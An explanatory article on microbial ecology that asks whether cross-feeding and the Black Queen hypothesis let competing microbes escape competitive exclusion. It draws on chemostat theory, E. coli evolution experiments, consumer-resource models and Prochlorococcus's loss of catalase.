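# Cross-feeding, the Black Queen hypothesis and whether mutual dependence keeps competitors from excluding one another

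## What is competitive exclusion, and why do so many microbes coexist in spite of it?

Cross-feeding is the growth of one organism on substances that another releases. It is common among bacteria and algae. Many of them cannot make some vitamin or amino acid they need, so they take it up from the surrounding water or soil, where their neighbours have leaked it. According to the Black Queen hypothesis, proposed in 2012, natural selection can favour losing the ability to make such a substance as long as others nearby still supply it. The result is a community whose members need one another and still compete for food. To ask whether this dependence keeps one competitor from excluding the rest, ecologists start from an older rule about how competition ends when nothing interferes with it.

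### The rule and its conditions

Under the competitive exclusion principle, two populations limited by the same single resource cannot coexist indefinitely at steady state, because the better competitor displaces the other. The limiting resource is the one whose shortage sets how fast a population grows. For example, algae in a lake with plenty of calcium and carbon will still stop growing when the phosphorus runs out.

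In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960), Garrett Hardin summarized the rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist" and admitted that all four words were ambiguous. If two populations do not interbreed, live in the same place and make their living in the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other eventually becomes extinct. The mathematical result also requires the environment to be uniform, so that the loser has no place where it does better, and to stay constant long enough for the competition to run its course.

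Hardin thought the condition of unequal growth was always met, since no two real processes run at exactly the same rate. To show why a tiny difference is enough, he imagined a savings bank with two depositors, one earning 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their joint holdings reach two million dollars, the bank takes back one million, from each in proportion to his share. The confiscations represent the finite food of any habitat. They don't change the ratio between the accounts, so the difference in interest keeps shifting it the same way until one man has all the money. Hardin gave no timetable, but starting from equal deposits, the man earning 2.01 percent would hold 99 percent of the money after about 47,000 years. A bacterial strain that divides every hour, with the same advantage per generation, would reach that share in a little over five years.

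Many ecologists call competitive exclusion Gause's law, after the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause, who tested it in the laboratory, but the idea is older. The naturalist Joseph Grinnell wrote in 1904 that of two species with much the same food habits, one will crowd out the other, and Vito Volterra in 1926 and Alfred Lotka in 1932 derived the result from equations. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause described adding twenty individuals of each of two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria, to tubes holding 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge, drew off the liquid and added a fresh, fixed dose of a single kind of bacterium. Every other day he also washed out the waste. He controlled food and waste this way because in earlier trials on oatmeal broth, *Paramecium* had suffered badly from a competitor in one recipe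 and hardly at all in a slightly different one, and he could not tell what was limiting growth.

Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook summary of his results, shows both outcomes. *Paramecium caudatum* died out when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia*, which also feeds mainly on floating bacteria. It coexisted with *P. bursaria*, which feeds mainly on yeast cells.

Hardin thought the name "Gause's principle" was undeserved, and quoted critics who said Gause had written nothing resembling it. The critics seem too harsh, since Gause did write that a species with any advantage will inevitably drive the other out completely, though he credited the point to earlier theorists.

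It is harder to say what such tubes prove, because when two species coexist, an ecologist who believes the principle will keep looking for some difference between them that everyone missed. Hardin accepted this circularity. He argued that Newton's first law can't be tested by itself either, because no body in the universe is free of forces, and that scientists test whole models, of which the principle is one part. The principle is useful because it implies that every apparent case of coexistence needs an explanation.

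### Why the lowest break-even point wins

The logic is clearest in a chemostat, a stirred vessel into which fresh medium flows at a steady rate while culture flows out at the same rate. The outflow removes cells, so a population maintains its numbers only if it grows as fast as the flow dilutes it. Populations grow faster when the limiting nutrient is more plentiful, so each has a break-even concentration of that nutrient, at which its growth exactly balances its losses. Above that concentration the population increases, and its feeding lowers the concentration.

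If two populations share the vessel, the one with the lower break-even level is still growing and consuming the nutrient when the concentration reaches the other's break-even level. It therefore lowers the concentration further, to its own break-even level, where the other population loses cells faster than it makes them.

For the usual saturating growth curve, the break-even level works out as

K × D / (m − D)

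where D is the dilution rate (the fraction of the vessel that the flow replaces per hour), m the population's maximum growth rate, and K the concentration at which it grows at half that maximum. Take some illustrative numbers. A sprinter has m = 1.0 per hour and K = 1.0 milligram per litre; a miser has m = 0.5 and K = 0.1. At a dilution rate of 0.2 per hour the sprinter breaks even at 0.25 milligrams per litre and the miser at about 0.07. The miser wins, although the sprinter grows twice as fast when food is abundant. Once the miser has taken over, the sprinter's numbers halve roughly every five hours. Raise the dilution rate to 0.45, with enough nutrient in the inflow, and the order flips: 0.82 for the sprinter against 0.90 for the miser. "Better competitor" always means better under particular conditions.

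Ecologists test for stable coexistence by checking mutual invasibility, which means that each type can increase from rarity when the other is established. At the slower flow, a few misers added to a vessel of established sprinters, where the nutrient is at 0.25, grow at 0.36 per hour, lose 0.2 per hour, and spread. A few sprinters added to established misers die out, so the misers exclude the sprinters. Both invasions could succeed only if each type did worse as it became more common, which is called negative frequency dependence. A single nutrient and a constant flow do not produce this effect.

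The same reasoning extends to several limiting resources. At steady state, each population's growth rate must equal the dilution rate, which gives one equation per population, with the resource concentrations as the unknowns. If there are more populations than resources, there are more equations than unknowns, and they share a solution only by coincidence. In general, then, no more species can coexist at steady state than there are limiting resources.

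The condition "at steady state" matters because real growth rates do not rise in straight lines with resource levels. If they did, a population's average growth would depend only on the average resource levels, so the same equations would apply to the averages and the limit on the number of species would also hold under fluctuations. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, pointed out that the earlier proofs all assumed straight-line growth, and they built a model in which any number of species can coexist on four resources. The steady-state version does not need that assumption. Yu and Sontag (2026), in *On non-monotonic steady state response curves*, offer another proof of the principle for models of consumers and resources, using diagrams that record only whether each variable raises or lowers another.

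### The paradox of the plankton

If competitive exclusion applied simply, open water would be close to a monoculture. Hutchinson (1961) explained why in *The Paradox of the Plankton*. Phytoplankton, the drifting microscopic algae of lakes and seas, mostly live on light, carbon dioxide and the same few dissolved minerals, and turbulent water offers them few separate places to live. Nutrient-addition experiments show that natural waters are strikingly poor in nutrients in summer, so competition should be severe. Yet tens of species share the same small volume of water.

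Hutchinson's favoured explanation, which he had first proposed twenty years earlier, was that the outcome of competition depends on how long one species takes to replace another compared with how long the environment takes to change. If replacement is much quicker, one species excludes the other. If it is much slower, as with birds and mammals, the competitors live through the whole range of conditions, and the outcome depends on how they fare across that range. If the two times are similar, as with algae that have generations of days or weeks, the advantage passes to another species before any of them has excluded the rest.

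He also recognized that species whose numbers rise and fall with the weather should occasionally die out, yet the sediments of Linsley Pond in Connecticut contain the same dominant diatoms through centuries or millennia. He therefore considered other explanations, including predators that limit one competitor but not another and, in lakes, new arrivals from populations living along the shore. Ecologists have since added patchiness in the water and fluctuations caused by competition itself.

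Changing weather explains coexistence less well for bacteria than for algae. Hutchinson acknowledged that fast-breeding bacteria in fairly constant surroundings may behave like laboratory animals, with one species excluding another before conditions change. If so, much of their coexistence needs a different explanation, such as dependence on vitamins made by other species, which he discussed in a single paragraph. Some phytoplankton need vitamins and others do not. If an efficient species needs a vitamin that a less efficient species makes in excess, he wrote, the two can reach a mixed equilibrium.

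The invasion test shows why the two species coexist. Where the vitamin maker is established, the vitamin is plentiful, so a few cells of the efficient species can spread. As they multiply, they use up the vitamin until it, rather than the mineral, limits their growth. They can then no longer lower the mineral to the level at which the maker would starve. The maker can also invade a vessel that has no makers, because the efficient species cannot live there. Hutchinson's example is therefore consistent with the rule that there can be no more coexisting species than limiting resources, since the maker adds a second limiting resource for the two species. A family of models deals with how far this can go in a community that lives on one supplied food and what its members make from it.

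### What microbes release, and what they lack

*Strengthen or Weaken* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews three forms of cross-feeding. In by-product cross-feeding, one strain lives on what another discards. In cooperative cross-feeding, a strain uses its own resources to make a product that benefits its partner. For example, in one experiment *Escherichia coli* came to secrete galactose, which fed the *Salmonella* that supplied them with an amino acid. In cross-protection, one strain secretes enzymes that break down a toxin, which lets its partner survive. Luo and colleagues define cross-feeding as an exchange from which both sides gain, but their account of how it evolves begins with one-way flow, so a wider definition that includes this is more useful.

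The by-product form depends on leakage, the escape of useful substances from cells. For some functions leakage is unavoidable. Gude, Pherribo and Taga (2020), in *Emergence of Metabolite Provisioning as a By-Product of Evolved Biological Functions*, give the example of siderophores, molecules that microbes release to capture iron and that any neighbour with the right uptake system can exploit. Fast-growing cells also shed acetate and lactate, which still contain usable energy. It is less obvious why a cell would release amino acids or vitamins, which it makes and uses internally.

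Gude and colleagues suggest two ways such substances could reach the water. Cells may overproduce them as insurance against running short and pump out the surplus. Cells also spill their contents when they burst, and viruses alone break open an estimated 20 to 40 percent of marine microbial biomass every day. Each release is brief, but under the "kill the winner" hypothesis, viruses attack whichever population is most abundant and then its successor, so overlapping collapses could provide a steady supply. This pattern of attack would also impose negative frequency dependence on the hosts. Gude and colleagues say that direct evidence for these coupled cycles is limited.

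An auxotroph is a cell that must take up some substance it needs but cannot make, while a prototroph makes all such substances itself. According to genome surveys cited by Gude and colleagues, most microbes are auxotrophs for at least one amino acid, vitamin-like cofactor or building block of DNA. Auxotrophy is most extreme in bacteria that live inside host cells, but it also occurs to a lesser extent in free-living ones. Researchers infer it in these surveys from genes that seem to be missing, so they can mistake an unfamiliar pathway for an absent one. Biologists call dependence obligate when an organism cannot grow at all without its partner, as when two auxotrophs grow together on a medium where neither could grow alone.

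### Three things that can persist

When ecologists say that a community "persists", they may mean that a function persists, such as making a particular vitamin. A function persists as long as any organism in the community performs it. A lineage, or line of descent, persists as long as particular ancestors have living descendants. A plurality persists as long as several units reproduce separately, whatever their ancestry.

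A community can stay diverse even when hardly any of its species persist throughout, as happened in a simulation by Shimada and Kaneko (2026) in *Cross-feeding yields high-dimensional chaos and coexistence of species beyond exclusion principle*. They let 300 model species leak and take up 30 chemicals. In runs that settled down or cycled regularly, the number of surviving species did not significantly exceed 30, the limit predicted from the number of resources. In the most chaotic runs, far more than 30 species were present at any moment and nearly all 300 appeared over time, but often none was present throughout. The model also keeps every population above a tiny floor, which represents migration or mutation, so a species that nearly disappears can always return, unlike a real lineage that dies out in a sealed vessel.

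Two other outcomes matter more for organisms that depend on one another. In the first, two auxotrophs each make what the other lacks, until a prototroph that makes both substances displaces them. Both functions survive, but the two lineages are gone and only one kind of organism remains. In the second, the partners join into one body that reproduces as a whole. Both functions and both lines of descent may then continue, while the number of independent units falls from two to one. Luo and colleagues leave open whether a cross-feeding consortium, a set of organisms that live by exchanging products, can become such a higher-level unit. A vitamin supply that held steady for a thousand generations would fit any of these histories. To tell them apart, a biologist would have to trace the descent of the cells and count the units that still reproduce on their own.

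## How does cross-feeding let several species live on one supplied food?

The number of resources limits how many species can coexist, whether those resources are supplied from outside or released by the organisms themselves. A cell that eats sugar seldom captures all its energy, and it releases the rest in simpler compounds that other cells can grow on. A vessel supplied with only one food may therefore contain several soon after cells start feeding.

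### Glucose, acetate and *E. coli*

*Stability of Cross-Feeding Polymorphisms in Microbial Communities* describes an experiment from the late 1980s in which Robert Helling and his co-workers founded a population of *E. coli* from one clone and kept it short of glucose in a chemostat for more than 750 generations. The population split into types that differed in how they took up glucose and in how fast they grew when food was plentiful, and these types coexisted. This contradicted an evolutionary counterpart of competitive exclusion proposed by the geneticist Hermann Muller. He had postulated that in a large asexual population in a simple environment, each fitter clone takes over completely until a still fitter one arises.

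Acetate explains much of how the strains coexist. CV103 takes up glucose faster than CV101 and releases acetate as waste, which CV101 can grow on but CV103 cannot. *Modeling microbial cross-feeding at intermediate scale portrays community dynamics and species coexistence* reports that a simple model of this exchange reproduced the growth of both strains and the level of acetate, whether the strains grew apart or together. The modellers tuned the parameters by hand, so the match shows that the exchange is enough to explain the data but does not rule out other causes.

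Rosenzweig, Sharp and colleagues (1994), in *Microbial evolution in a simple unstructured environment*, interpreted the result as a division of resources that might illustrate how new species begin in asexual organisms. They traced the strains' different patterns of acetate release and uptake to mutations affecting acetyl-coenzyme A synthetase, an enzyme cells use to bring acetate back into their metabolism. Some mutations left the enzyme permanently switched on, and others disabled it.

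A third strain, CV116, lived in the same vessel. According to *Fitness and Productivity Increase with Ecotypic Diversity among Escherichia coli Strains*, one strain specialized in glucose and released acetate, glycerol and glycerol-3-phosphate, which the other two scavenged. Three strains on four usable compounds stay within the exclusion principle's limit, even though the experimenters supplied only glucose. *Acetate and glycerol are not uniquely suited for the evolution of cross-feeding* reports that in 11 of 15 chemostat experiments, an initially uniform population evolved types that coexisted for hundreds of generations.

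### The invasion test with invented numbers

Invented numbers can illustrate why the acetate eater survives. Strain A needs at least 1 unit of glucose to maintain its population, and strain B needs at least 3. If glucose is the only food, A lowers it to 1 unit and B dies out. Now suppose A releases acetate, which accumulates to 5 units when nothing eats it, and B can live on acetate alone at 2 units or more. B then survives because acetate accumulates above the level it needs.

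When a few cells of B enter a vessel where A is established, glucose is at 1 unit, which is too little for B, but acetate is at 5 units, so B grows. As B multiplies, it lowers the acetate level. If B can use both foods at once and its gains from them add up, the glucose covers a third of its needs, so B stops increasing when the acetate falls to about 1.3 units.

In the reverse test, a few cells of A are added to a vessel of established B, which is assumed to release nothing useful. B keeps glucose at 3 units and A needs only 1, so A grows. Both invasions succeed, so neither strain can exclude the other. B is still the weaker competitor for glucose, but it survives because A produces a second food as it grows. B does worse as it becomes more common because it uses that food up.

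The efficient alga in Hutchinson's example needed the vitamin as well as its minerals, whereas B can eat acetate instead of glucose. In both cases the first species supplies the second with something that the first does not use up.

B could not invade if A left only 1 unit of acetate, or if A ate its own acetate down to 1 unit. A strain C that could break even on either 0.9 units of glucose or 1.2 units of acetate would displace both A and B. Lasting coexistence therefore requires that something prevent one cell from growing well on both foods. *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential* mentions one proposal, that *E. coli* faces a trade-off between growing fast on glucose and growing fast on acetate, which mutations can't easily break.

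### Does the arrangement last?

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, which began in 1988, has followed twelve populations of *E. coli* for more than 70,000 generations. Each morning researchers move about 1 percent of each population to fresh medium with a little glucose. By generation 6,500, one population, Ara-2, contained two lineages, named L and S for the large and small colonies they form on agar plates.

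*Metabolic modelling in a dynamic evolutionary framework predicts adaptive diversification of bacteria* used a computer model of metabolism to predict that L would specialize in glucose and release acetate, which S would eat. It then reported a test of what S was eating, using one clone from each lineage. After the L clone had grown for 24 hours, the liquid it left behind contained acetate. Once the S clone had grown in that liquid, acetate was no longer detectable.

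*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that L and S coexisted for more than 14,000 generations. Both kept evolving during that time, and no single strain like strain C in the invented example arose to replace them both. Ara-2 is not exceptional, since *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that nine of the twelve populations evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations.

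Acetate explains only part of this coexistence. The glucose in Lenski's flasks runs out every day, so conditions never reach the steady state that the exclusion principle assumes. L grows faster while glucose lasts, whereas S is better at using acetate and at surviving once the glucose is gone. *Beware batch culture* predicts that such daily cycles of feeding and starvation, together with the changes that bacteria make to their own surroundings, favour this kind of split. The chemostat strains are clearer evidence for cross-feeding because glucose flows into their vessel at a constant rate.

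Another experiment tested whether the split would happen again. The experimenters grew an S clone from about generation 6,500 in twelve separate cultures, without any L, for nine days, or about 60 generations. Two of the twelve then contained a mixture of large and small colonies, and genetic checks ruled out contamination. Two is a small fraction, but 60 generations is a short time, and the result suggests that bacteria soon fill the role of a missing partner.

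An acetate eater may increase a community's total cell density as well as its number of types, because it lives on a resource that would otherwise go unused (*Disruption of cross-feeding interactions by invading taxa can cause invasional meltdown*).

### A model of a whole community

With hundreds of species and by-products, nobody can check every pair by hand. Ecologists use the microbial consumer-resource model, which extends an older model of competition by the ecologist Robert MacArthur. Mehta and Marsland (2021), in *Cross-feeding shapes both competition and cooperation in microbial ecosystems*, give a standard version. If all resources carry the same energy per unit, and the units are chosen to remove conversion factors, the abundance Nᵢ of species i changes as

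dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ × [(1 − λ) × Σₐ cᵢₐRₐ − uᵢ]

Here Rₐ is the concentration of resource a, cᵢₐ is the rate at which species i takes it up, and Σₐ means a sum over all resources. The leakage fraction λ is the share of a cell's food energy that it releases in by-products, so 1 − λ is the share it keeps. The upkeep uᵢ is the energy a cell of species i must keep for its population not to shrink.

Each resource changes as

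dRₐ/dt = sₐ − wRₐ − Σᵢ cᵢₐNᵢRₐ + λ × Σₖ Pₐₖ (Σᵢ cᵢₖNᵢRₖ)

The first term is the supply from outside, which is zero for every resource except the supplied food. The second is loss by washout or decay, and the third is what the organisms eat. The last term adds up what they leak while eating each resource k, which the matrix P divides among the resources. Pₐₖ is the fraction of the energy leaked from resource k that comes out as resource a, so each column adds up to 1. For example, if cells that eat glucose put 70 percent of the leaked energy into acetate and 30 percent into glycerol, the glucose column has 0.7 for acetate, 0.3 for glycerol and zeros elsewhere.

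Leakage does not create energy. Suppose that cells leak half the energy they take up (λ = 0.5) and that every by-product is eventually eaten. Cells that eat one unit of glucose keep half a unit and leak half. Cells that eat the leaked half keep a quarter and leak a quarter, and so on. The community keeps one unit in total, as it would without leakage, but its cells have eaten two units of food, counting the by-products. If λ is 0.8, the first cells keep only a fifth of the energy and leave four fifths to others as by-products.

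Leakage affects competition for the supplied food as well as adding new foods. The break-even concentration of a species that lives on the supplied food alone is u / ((1 − λ) × c). With u at 0.2 and c at 1, this is 0.2 units without leakage, 0.4 at λ = 0.5 and 1.0 at λ = 0.8. A leakier community leaves more of the supplied food uneaten because each species keeps less of what it eats. When every species has the same leakage fraction, the order of break-even levels does not change, so the best competitor for the supplied food remains the best and the others survive by eating other foods.

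The model's equations include both competition and cooperation. A species helps species that eat its by-products and harms species that share its diet, and it may do both to the same neighbour. To separate the two effects, Mehta and Marsland studied large random communities with one supplied resource. They used approximations from statistical physics and checked them against simulations with 300 by-products and λ = 0.8. They measured competition by how much the diets of the available species overlapped.

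They found that the average level of by-products depended on leakage and on how fast the whole community consumed them, but hardly on which species were present or how similar their diets were. The distribution of abundance among species, and the fraction that survived, depended mainly on diet overlap and only weakly on leakage. Cross-feeding determines what there is to eat, but species that eat the same by-product compete for it just as they would for a supplied food.

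Leakage can still affect diversity. Without any leakage, one supplied food supports one species. Faul, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Feasibility of Microbial Consumer-Resource Model*, cite earlier simulations with a single supplied resource in which more leakage let more species survive. The two findings may differ because Mehta and Marsland's result is an approximation for communities with ample energy, where many by-products are already circulating.

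In the standard model, every species also produces the same by-products from the same food, on the grounds that the basic chemistry of metabolism is nearly universal. This simplifies the mathematics but is wrong for the *E. coli* strains, which coexist because they handle acetate differently.

### How many species can coexist?

Faul and colleagues proved that, in this model, a community with more species than resources cannot keep all of its species, though some may survive.

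The proof assumes that leaked energy spreads evenly over all the resources, that every resource enters from outside at the same rate and decays at the same rate, and that resource levels adjust much faster than populations do. It also assumes that uptake rates and upkeep requirements are random, which excludes exact coincidences. The equal supply rate is the most important restriction here, because it means the proof does not strictly cover a vessel that receives only glucose.

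Faul and colleagues also give a less formal argument that does not depend on how the resources arrive. It puts the familiar count of equations and unknowns in geometric form. On a graph of glucose against acetate, the combinations at which a strain exactly breaks even form a straight line. The lines for strains A and B in the invented example cross at 1 unit of glucose and 1.3 of acetate, and a third strain's line would pass through that point only by coincidence. Like the original count, this argument assumes that the populations settle down.

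Having enough resources does not guarantee that species will coexist. Mehta and Marsland found that in large random communities, the number of surviving species is at most half the number of resources. They derived this stricter limit with methods from physics, whereas Faul and colleagues proved the looser one. Vessman, Gerlee and Lundh (2015), in *Estimating the probability of coexistence in cross-feeding communities*, generated random sets of three species that feed on a supplied nutrient and on one another's waste. Even when every pair in a set could coexist on its own, all three coexisted only about half the time. Testing strains in pairs can therefore lead an ecologist to the wrong conclusion about the whole community.

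Among the simulated communities of Shimada and Kaneko that never settled down, only the chaotic ones clearly escaped the limit. Chaos appeared when each species took up more kinds of chemical than it leaked, so that many species competed for the same leaked substances. It never occurred when species leaked more kinds than they took up. In an intermediate form of chaos, at most about 40 species were present at a time and a core of fewer than 30 remained throughout, unlike in the strongest chaos.

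The population floor that lets lost species return in these simulations is far below one cell. Shimada and Kaneko set it at 10⁻¹⁶ and counted a species as present once it rose above about 10⁻⁸. If a population of about 1 in the model corresponds to the roughly 10¹² cells of an abundant species in a litre of dense culture, the floor is a ten-thousandth of a cell. The model also has no explicit outside supply and treats the 30 chemicals as products of the species themselves, so it does not directly represent life on one supplied food.

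### Soil and leaf microbes on a single sugar

A few evolved strains of *E. coli* can share one food, and in 2018 Joshua Goldford and his co-workers showed that wild communities can too. They took microbes from twelve samples of soil and plant leaves, each containing 110 to 1,290 distinct DNA variants, a rough stand-in for species. They grew the microbes in a medium with glucose as the only carbon source and moved 1/125 of each culture into fresh medium every 48 hours. They did this twelve times, for about 84 generations.

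Most glucose cultures stabilized after about 60 generations, and every one still contained between 4 and 17 variants, not the single species expected if only the best glucose eater could survive. Cultures contained 4 to 22 variants on citrate and 6 to 22 on leucine. The species differed from culture to culture, even among replicates from the same sample, but the families were much the same. The bacterial families Enterobacteriaceae and Pseudomonadaceae dominated on glucose. A computer program could use the mix of families to identify which of the three foods a culture had received, with about 97 percent accuracy.

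To test whether by-products were responsible, the team isolated four bacteria that made up about 97 percent of one community. Each could grow on glucose alone, so they were competitors. The team grew each one alone until it had used up all the detectable glucose, filtered out the cells, and gave the remaining liquid to the others as their only carbon source. Every isolate grew on the leftovers of every other, about as well as on glucose. Growth often paused and resumed several times, which suggests that the cells were using up one by-product and switching to another. The four isolates coexisted when the team mixed them again.

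The same thing seemed to happen in the other communities. The team regrew 95 of them, and glucose had run out in all of them after 24 hours. The communities then added about 25 percent more biomass on average during the next day. This figure probably understates the importance of by-products, because cells could also have eaten them while glucose remained. The team saw few burst cells under the microscope, so living cells probably secreted most of the food, although dead cells may have contributed. In a consumer-resource model without by-products, only the best glucose consumer survived. When the team added random by-products, the model reproduced the main features of the real communities.

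The team also found several taxa in cultures that it shook vigorously, so coexistence did not require separate places to live. Space may still matter in nature. Kocka, Redford and colleagues (2026), in *Nutrient limitation drives Turing instabilities in cross-feeding microbial communities*, added diffusion to the consumer-resource model and simulated communities of up to 20 strains. Nearly every community became patchy when leakage was high and the food supply was barely enough to keep the community alive. By-products build up around cells and promote growth nearby, while competition for the supplied food limits growth farther away. In a simplified version where by-products diffuse as fast as the supplied food and cells take up both equally fast, clumps form only when cells leak more than half of what they consume. Models that assume perfect mixing are therefore most likely to be inaccurate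 where food is scarce and cells depend most on their neighbours.

*Nutrient dominance governs the assembly of microbial communities in mixed nutrient environments*, a later study by the group that ran the 2018 experiment, describes stable communities on a single carbon source as a routine result. "Stable" here refers to a short period by evolutionary standards. After 84 generations, a species that grew 1 percent more slowly than its rival would still have more than half of its starting ratio to that rival, so the 2018 experiment could not distinguish permanent coexistence from very slow exclusion. The *E. coli* lineages have lasted far longer, but there are only two of them in each population. The 2018 experiment also doesn't test the limit on species number very closely, because growth on leftover liquid shows that the liquid contains food, but not how many different by-products limit growth.

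## Why would selection favour losing a function that neighbours leak?

The four bacteria that Goldford's team isolated fed on one another's by-products, but each could also grow on glucose alone. Many other microbes need their neighbours because an ancestor lost the gene for an essential function. One would expect natural selection to weed out such a mutant, so its success needs explaining.

Bacteria lose some genes by chance. Those that live inside a host often pass to the next host in small numbers, and in a small group a damaged gene can replace the working one by chance (genetic drift). Drift is a poor explanation in the open ocean, where populations are too large for chance to override selection and some of the most abundant bacteria have unusually small genomes. Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012), in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, proposed that selection itself removed genes there, including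 genes for vital functions. A cell saves resources by losing a function that uses many of them, and it gives up little if its neighbours leak the benefit of that function.

### The card nobody wants

The Black Queen hypothesis is named after the queen of spades in Hearts, a card game in which players try to score as few points as possible. The queen is worth as many points as all the other cards combined, so everyone tries to avoid taking it, but someone has to. The name also plays on the older Red Queen hypothesis, the idea that species must keep evolving just to hold their place against evolving enemies.

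Morris and colleagues list four features that their examples share. The function uses energy or nutrients that a cell could save by losing it. It is leaky, so its benefit unavoidably reaches neighbours. It is vital to the community as well as to the cell that performs it. Only some members of the community perform it. The first three are conditions for the process, and the fourth is better understood as its result. Lineages that lose the function become beneficiaries, and those that still perform it become helpers, perhaps only because they were slowest to change.

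Nitrogen fixation, which turns nitrogen gas into a form that cells can use, seems to fit the Black Queen hypothesis. It is among the most energy-intensive things a cell can do, some of the product escapes, and life in many waters depends on it. Yet nitrogen fixers make up less than 1 percent of the cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) in the oceans. *Pelagibacter*, one of the most common bacteria in the sea, may be another example. It has lost the genes that related marine bacteria use to convert sulphate into the form of sulphur that cells need, and it relies on a sulphur compound that algae release.

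### The missing gene in *Prochlorococcus*

The hypothesis grew out of a puzzle about *Prochlorococcus*, a cyanobacterium less than a thousandth of a millimetre across and the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth. According to *Quantification of the coupled dynamics of marine microbes and reactive oxygen species*, it and its larger relative *Synechococcus* account for up to about half of the carbon fixed in the sea. Sunlight acting on dissolved organic matter produces hydrogen peroxide in surface water, and rain adds more. Most organisms that live with oxygen make enzymes that break peroxide down. The gene *katG* encodes one of these enzymes, catalase-peroxidase, which contains a lot of iron. Most *Synechococcus* genomes contain *katG*, but none of the *Prochlorococcus* genomes sequenced by 2012 did.

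The family tree of *katG* suggests that the common ancestor of the two groups had the gene and that *Prochlorococcus* lost it. Bacteria often pick up *katG* from one another, and *Prochlorococcus* strains seem to have acquired many other genes this way. If *katG* were worth having, some strain would probably have regained it.

Morris, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes for Growth*, measured how much peroxide builds up in seawater without microbes to remove it. They filtered the microbes out of surface water from eleven stations in the Atlantic and Pacific, where peroxide was around 100 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre), and left the water in strong sunlight for a day. Peroxide rose to 800 nanomolar on average, a level that killed all the surface-dwelling types of *Prochlorococcus* they tested.

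They also tested how other bacteria help. *Prochlorococcus* grew poorly from a few cells in a sterilized medium containing 200 nanomolar peroxide. It grew well if the bacterium *Alteromonas* had lived in the medium for a day beforehand, even though the experimenters had then filtered *Alteromonas* out. When they put the peroxide back, the benefit vanished. This is good evidence that *Alteromonas* helped in that experiment by removing peroxide, not by supplying a nutrient. It is weaker evidence that catalase was responsible, because *Alteromonas* mutants with a disabled catalase gene still removed peroxide from liquid cultures and still helped, presumably using other enzymes. *Alteromonas* may also help in other ways. *Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus* describes a benefit from substances that *Alteromonas* releases.

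Peroxide removal is leaky because peroxide passes through cell membranes about as easily as water does. As a cell destroys the peroxide inside itself, more diffuses in from outside, which lowers the concentration around nearby cells. *Alteromonas* protects *Prochlorococcus* in this way, as a side effect of protecting itself.

*Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* (Martínez-Cano, Reyes-Prieto and colleagues, 2015) reviews two other explanations for small genomes in free-living microbes. The first, streamlining, holds that selection in nutrient-poor water favours small cells that need few resources, and so removes superfluous genes. This is compatible with the Black Queen hypothesis, which adds that a gene can become superfluous because neighbouring cells supply its function.

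The second explanation is a serious alternative. Strains that mutate quickly may have done well when *Prochlorococcus* was colonizing new depths of the ocean, and mutation would then have destroyed genes of modest value faster than selection could preserve them. Its proponents point out that selection for saving resources should also have shortened proteins, but the proteins of small-genome strains are about as long as those of their relatives. Martínez-Cano and colleagues answer that selection may have been too weak to shorten proteins.

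Genome comparisons can show that a gene is missing, but they seldom show whether losing it was an advantage at the time. Either way, today's surface strains depend on neighbours for protection from peroxide.

### How much help makes a loss worthwhile?

Morris and colleagues turned the argument into a comparison of a benefit, B, with a cost, C. The benefit comes from needing less of whatever nutrient limits growth. If an ancestral cell contains an amount QA of that nutrient and a mutant without the gene contains QM, then

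B = (QA − QM) / QA

Without catalase-peroxidase, a *Prochlorococcus* cell needs about 0.2 percent less iron, so where iron limits growth, the advantage of losing the gene (B) is about 0.002. For comparison, all twelve of Lenski's *E. coli* populations lost a group of genes, and that loss gave them an advantage of about 1 percent.

A mutant that saves 0.2 percent by losing the function can take over the population if the saving lasts. If the ancestor doubles once a day (a growth rate of about 0.69 per day) and the saving speeds up growth in proportion, the mutant's growth rate is higher by 0.002 × 0.69, or about 0.0014 per day. Morris and colleagues put the world population of *Prochlorococcus* at 10²⁵ cells. For one mutant cell to grow to 99 percent of that population, the ratio of mutants to ancestors must rise about 10²⁷-fold, which at this rate takes a little under 125 years. The mutants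 remain a minority for about the first 114 years.

The calculation treats a quarter of the Earth's surface as one well-stirred vessel, so the real spread would be slower. It also ignores chance, and a lone mutant with so small an advantage will probably die out before its descendants become numerous. In a population of that size, though, the same mutation would occur repeatedly. Even if the spread took a thousand times longer than calculated, that would be short compared with the age of the group. Martínez-Cano and colleagues estimate that some of its lineages are more than 80 million years old.

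The cost depends on how much of the function the mutant still receives. Let k stand for the total amount of the function that a cell experiences, for example how fast peroxide disappears around it:

k = k₀ + Σᵢ NᵢLᵢkᵢ

Here k₀ is the cell's own remaining activity. For each strain i in the community, Nᵢ is its density, kᵢ is how much of the function each of its cells performs, and Lᵢ is its leakiness, the share of that activity that benefits others. Let kM be the amount that a cell needs in order to grow at its maximum rate, μM, and let μ₀ be its growth rate with none of the function at all. If growth rises in a straight line between these two points, the fraction of its maximum growth that the mutant loses is

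C = (kM − k) × (μM − μ₀) / (μM × kM)

For a mutant that cannot live without the function, μ₀ is zero and the formula shrinks to

C = (kM − k) / kM

This is the unmet share of the mutant's need. If its neighbours supply 95 percent of what it needs, the cost is 5 percent.

The mutant spreads as long as B is greater than C. As it spreads it replaces cells that performed the function, so k falls and C rises, until the two are equal and further loss no longer pays. Setting B = C and solving for k gives

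k = (1 − B) × kM

Loss stops once neighbours meet only 99.8 percent of the mutant's need if B is 0.002, or only 80 percent if B is 0.2. In the second case, a mutant that needs a fifth less iron per cell can make 1.25 cells from the iron its ancestor needs for one. If the shortfall in what neighbours supply then slows the mutant to 80 percent of full speed, the two grow equally fast.

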